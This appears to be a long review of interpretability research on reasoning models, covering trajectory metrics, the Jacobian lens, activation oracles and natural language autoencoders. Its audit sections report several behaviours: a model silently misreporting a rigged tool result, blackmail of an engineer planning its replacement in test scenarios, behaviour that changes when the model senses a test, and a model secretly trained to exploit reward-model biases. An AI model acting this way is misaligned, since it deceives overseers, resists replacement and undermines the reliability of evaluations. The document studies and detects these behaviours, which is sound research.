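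The researchers also stress that the gain in mathematics was largest for the models with the weakest probes, with a correlation of −0.93 on GSM8K. Part of this correlation follows from defining the gain as the new AUROC minus the old one. The gain would be largest for the weakest probes even if the second classifier did equally well on every model.

The method is mainly meant to catch harmful responses that follow a harmless-looking chain of thought. The pooled probe and the second classifier each caught about 40% of these at a 5% false-positive rate, with no significant difference between them. The features that best predicted harm mainly described where the curve ended, which is close to a single reading. For harmful responses, the evidence that pooling helps is much stronger than the evidence that movement does.

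Volatility mattered more in mathematics. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues held out one category of MATH problems at a time, the second classifier beat the pooled probe in 38 of 49 tests, by 0.063 on average. But for the five Qwen and Llama models, a classifier trained on MATH gave no gain on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K gave none on MATH. Accuracy almost peaked after 5% of the chain of thought. A model has barely started on the problem by then, so the classifier may mostly be recognising hard problems, though the researchers take the early peak to mean that unstable reasoning shows up immediately.

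### How length changes a distance score

Measures that work directly with distances have a further difficulty, which a two-dimensional example can show. Suppose a short trace moves from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4). A longer trace makes the same two moves, then goes from (3, 4) to (3, 3) and back twice, as might happen if the model repeated a check.

| Measure | Short path, 2 moves | Long path, 6 moves |
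|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 7 | 11 |
| Average distance per move | 3.5 | 1.83 |
| Distance from start to end | 5 | 5 |
| Distance from start to end, per move | 2.5 | 0.83 |

The total distance grows with every extra move, even though both paths end at the same point. Dividing by the number of moves stops this growth, but the average can then fall as the path gets longer. Reasoning models tend to write more when they get a problem wrong, so a score that rises or falls with length can seem to detect errors when it mostly measures length. A fair test has to compare the score with a token count, or compare traces of similar length.

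### Chain-of-Embedding and StALT

Chain-of-Embedding (Yiming Wang et al., 2024) is an early measure of movement across layers. It averages each layer's hidden states over all tokens, giving a path h̄^0 → h̄^1 → … → h̄^L from the first layer to the last. Its scores combine the lengths and angles of the moves along this path, and computing them requires no labelled traces.

Later tests gave inconsistent results. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used one version of the score to predict correct answers on MATH-500. Its AUROC was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but 0.29 for Qwen3-8B, where wrong answers usually scored higher than correct ones. Someone without labelled traces couldn't tell whether a high score indicated a correct answer or a wrong one.

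Furuya and Tanimura propose a different score, StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition), which combines both kinds of movement:

W[t, l] = exp(Δ_layer[t, l]/τ) / Σ_k exp(Δ_layer[t, k]/τ),

StALT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_t Σ_l W[t, l] · Δ_time[t, l],

where T is the number of generated tokens and τ controls how unequal the weights are. In words, StALT is the average distance between neighbouring tokens' hidden states, with most of the weight on the layers that change the vector most. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, the AUROC stayed at 0.777 for every τ from almost 0 to 10. Near 0, all the weight goes to the layer with the largest change, so in this case StALT amounts to measuring movement at one layer per token.

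Furuya and Tanimura tested StALT on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions and compared it with token probabilities, entropy, Chain-of-Embedding and token count. Token count was the strongest of these baselines. Across five reasoning models and five sets of questions, token count had the higher AUROC in 12 of 25 cases and StALT in 9, with 4 ties. All nine cases in which StALT did better were on Qwen3 models, the family in which they first noticed the pattern. On SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b, token count had the higher AUROC in every case.

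StALT is averaged over tokens, so it doesn't automatically grow with trace length. It also predicted correctness within groups of Qwen3-4B traces of similar length on MATH-500, so it contains some information beyond length, at least for this model and these problems.

The paper also interprets StALT as a marker of internal reasoning, but its evidence is mixed. When the researchers turned on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, StALT rose on a set of mathematics problems, as they had predicted, but fell on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, although accuracy there improved. They suggest that recalling facts diluted the signal in the longer traces. If StALT can fall while the model reasons more and does better, its value doesn't show how much reasoning took place.

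### Progress and stability in TRACED

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, measure how far a trace gets and how sharply it turns. Their method, TRACED, starts from the last layer's hidden states and rescales them so that distances reflect changes in the model's scores for the next token. It then keeps the eight directions in which the movements of correct and incorrect traces differ most. If z_t is the resulting vector of eight numbers at token t, "progress" is

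M = ‖z_T − z_0‖ / T,

the distance from start to end divided by the number of tokens. "Stability" depends on the curvature at each token,

κ_t = √(‖v_t‖²‖a_t‖² − (v_t · a_t)²) / (‖v_t‖³ + ε),

where v_t is the current move, a_t is the next move minus the current one, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. K is the average of κ_t over the trace, and a low K counts as stable. A simple statistical classifier then predicts correctness from M and K. Unlike StALT, TRACED needs labelled traces, both to choose the eight directions and to fit the classifier.

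Jiang and colleagues tested the method on four models and six datasets covering mathematics, science, theorems, social situations and fables. On a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion weights, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. It beat token probabilities and Chain-of-Embedding on all six datasets. It also beat the better of two probes on single hidden states by 0.071 on GPQA, but by only 0.002 on MATH and 0.001 on the fables.

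Dividing by T doesn't remove the effect of length on M. In the paper, the distance from start to end grows roughly as T^0.82 in correct traces and T^0.53 in incorrect ones. Random moves would give about T^0.5. If these rates hold, doubling a trace's length lowers M by about 12% for correct traces and 28% for incorrect ones, so a low M can partly reflect a long trace. The baselines don't include token count. TRACED worked about equally well on problems that needed few, several or many reasoning steps, but this is only a partial check because the number of necessary steps isn't the same as the number of tokens.

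The curvature formula also fits its interpretation poorly. Jiang and colleagues link high curvature to "hesitation loops", in which a model alternates between exploring and reconsidering. In the two-dimensional example, the turn at (3, 0) has a curvature of 0.44, but the formula gives exactly zero for each complete reversal between (3, 4) and (3, 3), so the hesitant path has the lower average, 0.09 against 0.44. The paper also describes curvature as independent of scale, but halving the length of every move doubles it, so high curvature may simply mean that the moves are small. K may still help to predict errors, but that wouldn't show that the model was hesitating.

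### Step-aware reasoning energy

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, measure movement across layers for a whole step at once. For step t and layer l, they put the hidden states of the step's tokens into a matrix H and compute G = HHᵀ, which contains a similarity score for every pair of tokens. After centring G to get G̃, they compare it with the same matrix one layer later:

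D_t^l = 1 − tr(G̃_t^l G̃_t^(l+1)) / (‖G̃_t^l‖ ‖G̃_t^(l+1)‖),  E_t = Σ_l D_t^l.

If the pattern of similarities stays the same, the fraction is 1 and D_t^l is 0. The "reasoning energy" E_t adds up the changes over all layers. Suppose a step contains "95", "minutes" and "35". If a layer brings the vectors for "95" and "35" closer together and leaves the one for "minutes" where it was, D_t^l rises. If the layer rotates all three vectors together, D_t^l stays at 0, although each vector has moved.

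The network applies the same layers to every token, so a step with low energy E_t doesn't use less computation than an equally long step with high energy. Wei and colleagues nevertheless call E_t a measure of computational effort.

The researchers studied three models with about 3 to 4 billion weights on mathematics, common-sense questions and questions that combine several facts. In Phi-4-mini's solutions to GSM8K problems, the final steps of wrong solutions tended to have lower energy than those of right ones. To predict wrong answers, the researchers trained a classifier on 12 statistics of each trace, seven about energy and five about the sequence of step types, which they had found by clustering. In the main results, the classifier also uses the token count, so these results don't isolate the contribution of energy. The researchers say that performance drops slightly without the token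 count.

They report the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). This needs a simple baseline, because flagging every trace as wrong already gives F1 = 2w/(1 + w), where w is the share of wrong traces. The table compares this baseline, calculated from the paper's data, with the reported scores:

| Model and questions | Wrong traces | Flag every trace | Token count | Energy, step types and token count |
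|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 34.8% | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.532 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 16.1% | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.293 |
| Phi-4-mini, MuSiQue | 95.0% | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.974 |

On these tests, the full classifier only matches or barely beats a baseline that ignores the input. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, token count alone scored 0.580 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, compared with 0.491 for the full classifier.

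### Modelling the path with drift and noise

Instead of scoring a finished path, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, try to predict where it will go next. They describe it with a stochastic differential equation, which is a rule for movement that is partly predictable and partly random:

dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW.

Here h is the hidden state and dh is its change over a short time dt. The drift μ is the average direction and speed of movement from the current point. The term dW is a tiny random push, and B sets its strength in each direction. Z is the regime, a label that we don't observe directly and that can switch from one moment to the next. Each regime has its own drift and noise. In the two-dimensional example, the drift at (3, 4) might point onwards in one regime and back towards (3, 3) in another.

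A model writes in separate tokens, so the researchers fit a version of the equation that takes one step per sentence. They recorded the last layer's hidden state after each sentence in about 9,800 traces from eight models, none of them a reasoning model in today's sense. After removing very small changes, they had about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and modelled the drift in the top 40 directions, which captured only about half of the variance.

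The fitted rule is

h_(t+1) = h_t + V(M_Z Vᵀh_t + b_Z) + noise,

where V contains the 40 directions, and M_Z and b_Z are a matrix and a vector that define the drift in regime Z. To fit four regimes, the researchers used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. The first estimates how likely each move is to belong to each regime, given the current drifts and noise levels. The second refits each regime's drift and noise to the moves, weighted by those probabilities. The two repeat until the results hardly change.

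On new traces, the model explained about 68% of the variance in the next hidden state according to the main text, and 74% according to a later table for what appears to be the same model. A single linear rule explained 51%, so switching between regimes clearly helped in either case. But the "noise" is everything the drift fails to predict. Some of it comes from the random choice of tokens, but some may come from earlier text that a rule based on the current hidden state and regime can't fully account for.

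A fitted model carried over better between tasks than between language models. After training on Llama-2-70B's GSM8K traces, it explained 73% of the variance on the same task and 65% on StrategyQA, but only 48% for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. The 48% figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the 40 directions in one language model were matched to those in the other.

These tests involve predicting the next activation, not whether the answer will be right. Carson and Reisizadeh came closer to predicting behaviour when they inserted misleading prompts into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT. After each sentence, they asked the language model whether a false claim was true. A version of their method with three regimes predicted whether the language model would accept the claim after about 50 sentences, with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. The paper gives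 the accuracy of simpler methods as 62% to 78% in the text but 52% to 68% in a table, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The comparison also lacks a probe on a single hidden state, which would be needed to show that modelling the movement added anything.

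## Can activations be translated into words?

A probe can detect only the property that researchers trained it to detect. A probe for correctness, for example, can't show that a model has mistaken an ordinary problem for a trick question. Methods that translate activations into words can reveal things that researchers didn't think to look for, but their output is harder to check. Researchers can compare a probe's score with a label, but they often have no independent record of what an activation contains to compare with a translation.

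### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, takes a vector from an intermediate layer and converts it into token probabilities as if it had come from the last layer. This works fairly well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, where the network represents the same content with different directions.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their method measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes from that point on. A Jacobian is a matrix of such effects, in which each entry gives the change in one output number per unit of change in one input number. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute the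 average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)],

where h_(ℓ,t) is the vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h_(final,t′) is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The average runs over both token positions and over 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h_ℓ, they compute

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here norm rescales the vector, the matrix W_U converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

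Averaging across texts separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one text. Suppose strengthening one direction raises the score of "hour" by 0.3 in a timetable problem, 0.2 in a recipe and 0.1 in a news report. The average is 0.2, so the lens links this direction with "hour". If another direction raises the score of "16" by 0.6 in one text and lowers it by 0.6 in another, the average is zero and the lens shows no link.

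### The J-space

Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has entries, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors might reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such combination. It typically accounts for only a small share of the variance in activations, and never more than 10%.

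The lens gave mostly noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. From there until about 92% of the way through, it returned words related to what the model was working on. In the last few layers, it mainly returned the next token.

### Silent intermediate steps

One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete it, the model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. In the middle layers, "spider" appeared in the lens, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the output. The researchers then measured how strongly the activation pointed along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts at every token and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

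On 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that fits the new intermediate step in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In longer calculations, the lens showed the intermediate results in order. When Opus 4.5 had to complete (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the lens ranked 21 highest at first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers.

Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that exchanging the animals doesn't change the answer merely because the vector for "spider" already contains part of the vector for "8". If that were the reason, both exchanges should work at the same layers.

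Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each intermediate concept, such as China, they averaged the activations from several prompts that implied it, then subtracted the average for all concepts. Typically, only 10% to 15% of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then exchanged either this part or the rest on 90 questions:

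| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged activations | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The part outside the J-space apparently has most of its effect by changing the J-space in later layers.

The same exchange can also change the answers to several questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In 192 tests with countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange worked 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. It was most reliable for countries and did poorly for number words. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space or represent them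 in directions that don't match the tokens. Either could make the lens unreliable for following a calculation like the train problem, despite its success with 21, 42 and 49.

### What the model loses without the J-space

The researchers also suppressed the J-space in Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, over a band of layers. They kept any vectors for the ten most likely next tokens so that the model could still output those tokens.

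With the widest band of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a passage, but on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets they fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

Suppression hurt the model's performance on GSM8K's school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps store results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. This fits the description of written reasoning as working memory, although a longer answer also gives a damaged model more chances to correct a mistake.

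A model also uses information that isn't in the J-space. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at the right length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when a question required the length of the line. In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations while the model answered questions about a Spanish passage. The model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens can therefore miss information the model is using and show words it isn't using for the task at hand.

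### What "workspace" may mean

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors that mostly work separately. In this theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all the processors can read. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the comparison and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

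Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see many parallels, including the J-space's limited capacity and its wide influence on the rest of the network. One of their reservations was that the draft they first read hadn't shown ignition, their term for the abrupt way information enters the workspace in the brain. A later experiment gave the model blends of two country names. Activations in the early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge this result but still say ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

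The commentators also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items that human working memory can hold. But several J-lens vectors can represent the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the lens at any one point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. The brain's workspace sustains its contents through feedback loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. The commentators suggested that the sequence of layers and the model's reading of its own output may partly make up for this.

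Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, divide the idea of a workspace into three claims of increasing strength:

- Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- The stream is a workspace in the theory's full sense, which also requires specialised modules that all receive the same information.

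They find the evidence strong that such representations exist, but not yet conclusive that the representations form a single stream. The lens selects directions that strongly affect the output, so one would expect those directions to have wide effects even if they had little else in common. Some attention modules copy J-space content especially well, but the published scores are averages, and each module might handle only fragments of it. Whether there is one stream affects how to interpret the lens. If all flexible reasoning went through a single stream that the lens captured well, a concept's absence from the lens output would be evidence that the model wasn't reasoning about it. If the representations were only loosely connected, the model could be reasoning about the concept somewhere else.

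Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He takes no firm position on the comparison with the brain. His group repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The results replicated in the tests with several languages and in those with misspelt words. On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, so the objection about overlapping vectors remains open for that model. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda says this could be because his group made mistakes or because the model is weaker.

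Nanda also expects the lens to miss concepts and to produce many false positives. The lens has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and his group found that the lens showed phrases such as "what does it mean" when a sentence was ambiguous, for example after a line of verse that the model had not yet identified as a poem or song. A model without such tokens might have the same internal signal, but the lens would have no token to represent it.

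### Activation Oracles

A list of single tokens often needs interpretation, so some researchers train a second language model to answer questions about activations in full sentences. Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 and called it LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on more varied data and tested them on tasks unlike those in their training. Each oracle is a copy of the model it examines, with a small set of additional trained weights.

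The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations come from, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, a program adds one activation to the vector at each placeholder:

h′_i = h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖,

where h_i is the oracle's own vector at placeholder i and v_i is the activation from the other model. The formula rescales v_i to the length of h_i. If h_i has length 10 and v_i has length 200, the program adds a vector of length 10 that points in the direction of v_i. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and this step puts them on a common scale.

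The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions to an assistant, for example about its tone, with activations from the resulting conversation
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true
- passages in which the oracle sees the activations of up to 20 tokens and has to write the tokens before or after them.

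The last task needs no labels, because the text itself supplies the right answer.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked the oracles about facts that other models were keeping secret. In a game called Taboo, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word that it was trained never to say. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. Another model received encoded instructions, which it followed without revealing them. The oracle was right about these 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. Methods that need no access to the internals, such as making the model continue a sentence that begins "The secret is", are also competitive. The oracle matched or beat the best of these on two of three tasks.

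The Taboo result is the better evidence that an oracle can do more than summarise a prompt. The secret word was in the model's weights and not in the text, and the oracle's training had included no activations from models with secrets. But the oracle failed to name the word in 79% of cases. Its accuracy improved when it received a single token's activation instead of the whole prompt's, so when an oracle fails to report something, the researcher may just have chosen the wrong tokens. These tests also concern fixed facts that a model had learned or been given, which is different from following a calculation as it develops.

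### Natural Language Autoencoders

To train an oracle on most kinds of question, researchers need activations with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by judging a description by whether one can rebuild the activation from it. One model, the activation verbaliser (AV), writes the description. Another, the activation reconstructor (AR), reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the average squared error

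L = E_h E_(z∼AV(h)) ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is an activation from the model under study and z is a description that the verbaliser writes for it.

Each round of training works as follows:

1. A program takes activations from one layer while the model under study reads ordinary text, and rescales each to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation in place of a token and writes several descriptions of at most about 500 tokens.
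3. The reconstructor, a copy of the same model's layers up to the chosen one, turns each description into a vector.
4. The program adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error. It trains the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that led to smaller errors.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E_h ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.8 and the reconstructor gives 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

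L does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Later training also penalised the verbaliser for departing too far from its earlier way of writing. In some early runs without the summaries, the error fell while the text turned into gibberish. The summaries keep the text readable, but the verbaliser starts by imitating one model's guesses about another model's processing.

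### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that result. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this account. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

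The audit also looked for test awareness, meaning signs that the model has recognised a situation as a test. For each transcript, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. If another model judged that any one of these descriptions referred to a test, they counted the transcript as aware. They compared this with how often the model mentioned being tested in its own text:

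| Transcripts from Opus 4.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations with awareness above 5% in the descriptions | 10 of 16 |
| Of these ten, evaluations in which the model never mentioned a test | 7 |
| Evaluations with spoken awareness above 5% | 1 of 16 |
| Ordinary coding sessions with awareness in the descriptions | 2 of 50 |

The two coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. The model often said it was being tested in only one evaluation, which gave it an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. In that evaluation, the order was reversed, and the descriptions showed awareness less often than the text did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to the sampling, because 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand will often miss a short remark. But the sampling can't explain why even the descriptions of tokens next to such remarks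 showed no sign of awareness.

No one can directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. Adding a vector that represents awareness of being tested to the activations increased the measured awareness on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting the vector decreased it. More realistic prompts led to equal or lower measured awareness on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

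These results are better evidence for differences between conditions than for the rates themselves, which the researchers say are not calibrated. A single positive description is enough for a transcript to count as aware, so the rate is sensitive to rare mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049). Some of the descriptions that counted only compare a question to a benchmark, for example by mentioning "MMLU-style" conventions. A verbaliser could write this because the question looks like one from MMLU, even if the model wasn't treating the situation as a test.

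The Jacobian lens gave similar signs in a related blackmail test of Sonnet 4.5, where "fake" and "fictional" appeared while the model was still reading the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for these and similar words, the model's stated awareness of being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. Nanda objects that removing the vectors may just stop the model from writing such words, and that the missing words could then affect its later decisions, though he still expects some real effect.

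### False statements and missing concepts

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text. One description, for a passage on Korean history, referred to a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable statements from many descriptions and compare them with the text. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about names, quotations and other details. Most of the false statements were still related to the subject. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training.

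The researchers advise users to read for themes and to give more weight to statements that recur at neighbouring tokens, since these were more likely to be true. They note that their analysis covers only statements about the text. It can't show how often statements about the model's suspicions or plans are true, although most users want the method for those statements. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because neighbouring activations are similar and can lead the verbaliser to make the same mistake.

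Concepts can also be missing from a verbaliser's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The output of a verbaliser for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models. The output for a layer two thirds of the way through included individual biases, such as a fondness for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

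The same researchers turned their verbalisers into oracles by training them on questions and answers. Small changes in a question's wording raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers consider such inventions harder to spot than a verbaliser's because the question suggests a plausible answer. They note that their training data were narrow, which probably made both problems worse.

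### Does a description describe the activation?

A verbaliser can get a high reward by summarising the input. The reconstructor contains the early layers of the model under study, so if a description repeated the whole text, those layers could recompute much of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some descriptions do quote the text word for word. They argue that the verbaliser can't copy everything because the training texts were longer than the descriptions, but a good summary might still let the reconstructor recover much of the activation. The researchers also say that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on all five of the tests they used to track description quality, so those tests can't show that the descriptions add anything to the text.

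The model with the secret training provides better evidence. An AI agent using a verbaliser could discover that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models, even without access to the training data. The verbaliser's training as a verbaliser had not included the invented documents about these biases, but it began as a copy of the secretly trained model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the biases. The researchers think that training it as a verbaliser brought out this latent knowledge. This is useful in an audit, but it leaves open whether a given statement came from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights.

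The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a code that identifies an activation without describing its contents, since the objective rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the right vector. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so little of the information depended on exact wording or order. It fell substantially when they removed contradictions or shortened the text to two or three sentences, but these changes also remove content.

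These tests make a code in the wording unlikely, but they wouldn't detect a code carried by the facts stated. The name of a king who isn't in the passage would survive both paraphrase and translation, and it could still help the reconstructor identify the kind of passage the activation came from. Consistent with this possibility, the paper also reports that deleting false statements related to the subject harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false statements, although deleting true ones harmed it most.

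Editing a description and observing how the model's behavior changes provides evidence that the words carry some of their ordinary meaning. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. These experiments support only the statements that the researchers edited, not the others in the same descriptions.

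The descriptions also require a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning stage took 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token trace requires generating about 5 million tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only matrix arithmetic for each activation, and Nanda notes that one can compute a nearly equivalent lens from 10 prompts instead of 1,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens, so users have to decide in advance which parts of a long trace to examine.

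## When does a model settle on its answer, and does its text say so?

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. If models often have their answers this early, much of the reasoning they write afterwards may not affect them. Researchers study this by measuring the same prefix in several ways and comparing how early each measurement gives the model's final answer.

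### Three ways to predict the final answer

*Reasoning Theater* makes this comparison for two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS-120B. Its questions come from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, and from GPQA-Diamond. MMLU mostly requires recall, while GPQA usually requires several steps of reasoning. Every question has four possible answers, A to D.

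At many points in each trace, the researchers predicted which letter the model would finally choose, right or wrong:

- An attention probe gave a probability for each letter, based on one layer's activations at all tokens so far.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning and used the model's own probabilities for the four letters.
- A text monitor named a letter, or "N/A" if the text did not yet lean towards one.

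The researchers trained the probe on random prefixes of MMLU traces, tested it on 528 other MMLU questions and applied it to GPQA without further training. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the first steps, and the monitor reached similar accuracy much later. On GPQA, all three started with low accuracy and improved together.

One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave answer B a probability above 90% as soon as the prompt ended. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. The paper calls such text performative, because it reads like deliberation even though the activations already indicate the answer with high confidence.

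A linear probe on single tokens predicted R1's MMLU answers only 31.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for guessing, while the attention probe reached 88.0%. Most tokens therefore don't carry the answer in a form that a linear probe can use, and the attention probe has to find the ones that do. It can keep relying on the same early tokens throughout the trace, so a flat curve doesn't prove that nothing changed at later tokens.

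Early answers were also less common in smaller models. For versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the probe's average accuracy over the trace rose with size from 55% to 73%. In the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. Small models may have to work out answers that large ones can recall.

### The performativity rate

To put a number on the difference between MMLU and GPQA, the paper compares how fast the accuracy curves rise. The researchers smoothed each curve, computed its slope at intervals of 5% of the trace and averaged the differences:

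performativity rate = |Δ_probe − Δ_monitor|,

where Δ is the slope of a method's accuracy. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over a trace and the monitor's from 0.40 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, so the rate is 0.45. If both rise from 0.30 to 0.90, the rate is zero.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
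| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, whose rate on GPQA is about half its rate on MMLU. A rate near zero doesn't prove that the text reveals everything, because a probe that scored 30 points higher than the monitor throughout the trace would also produce a rate of zero.

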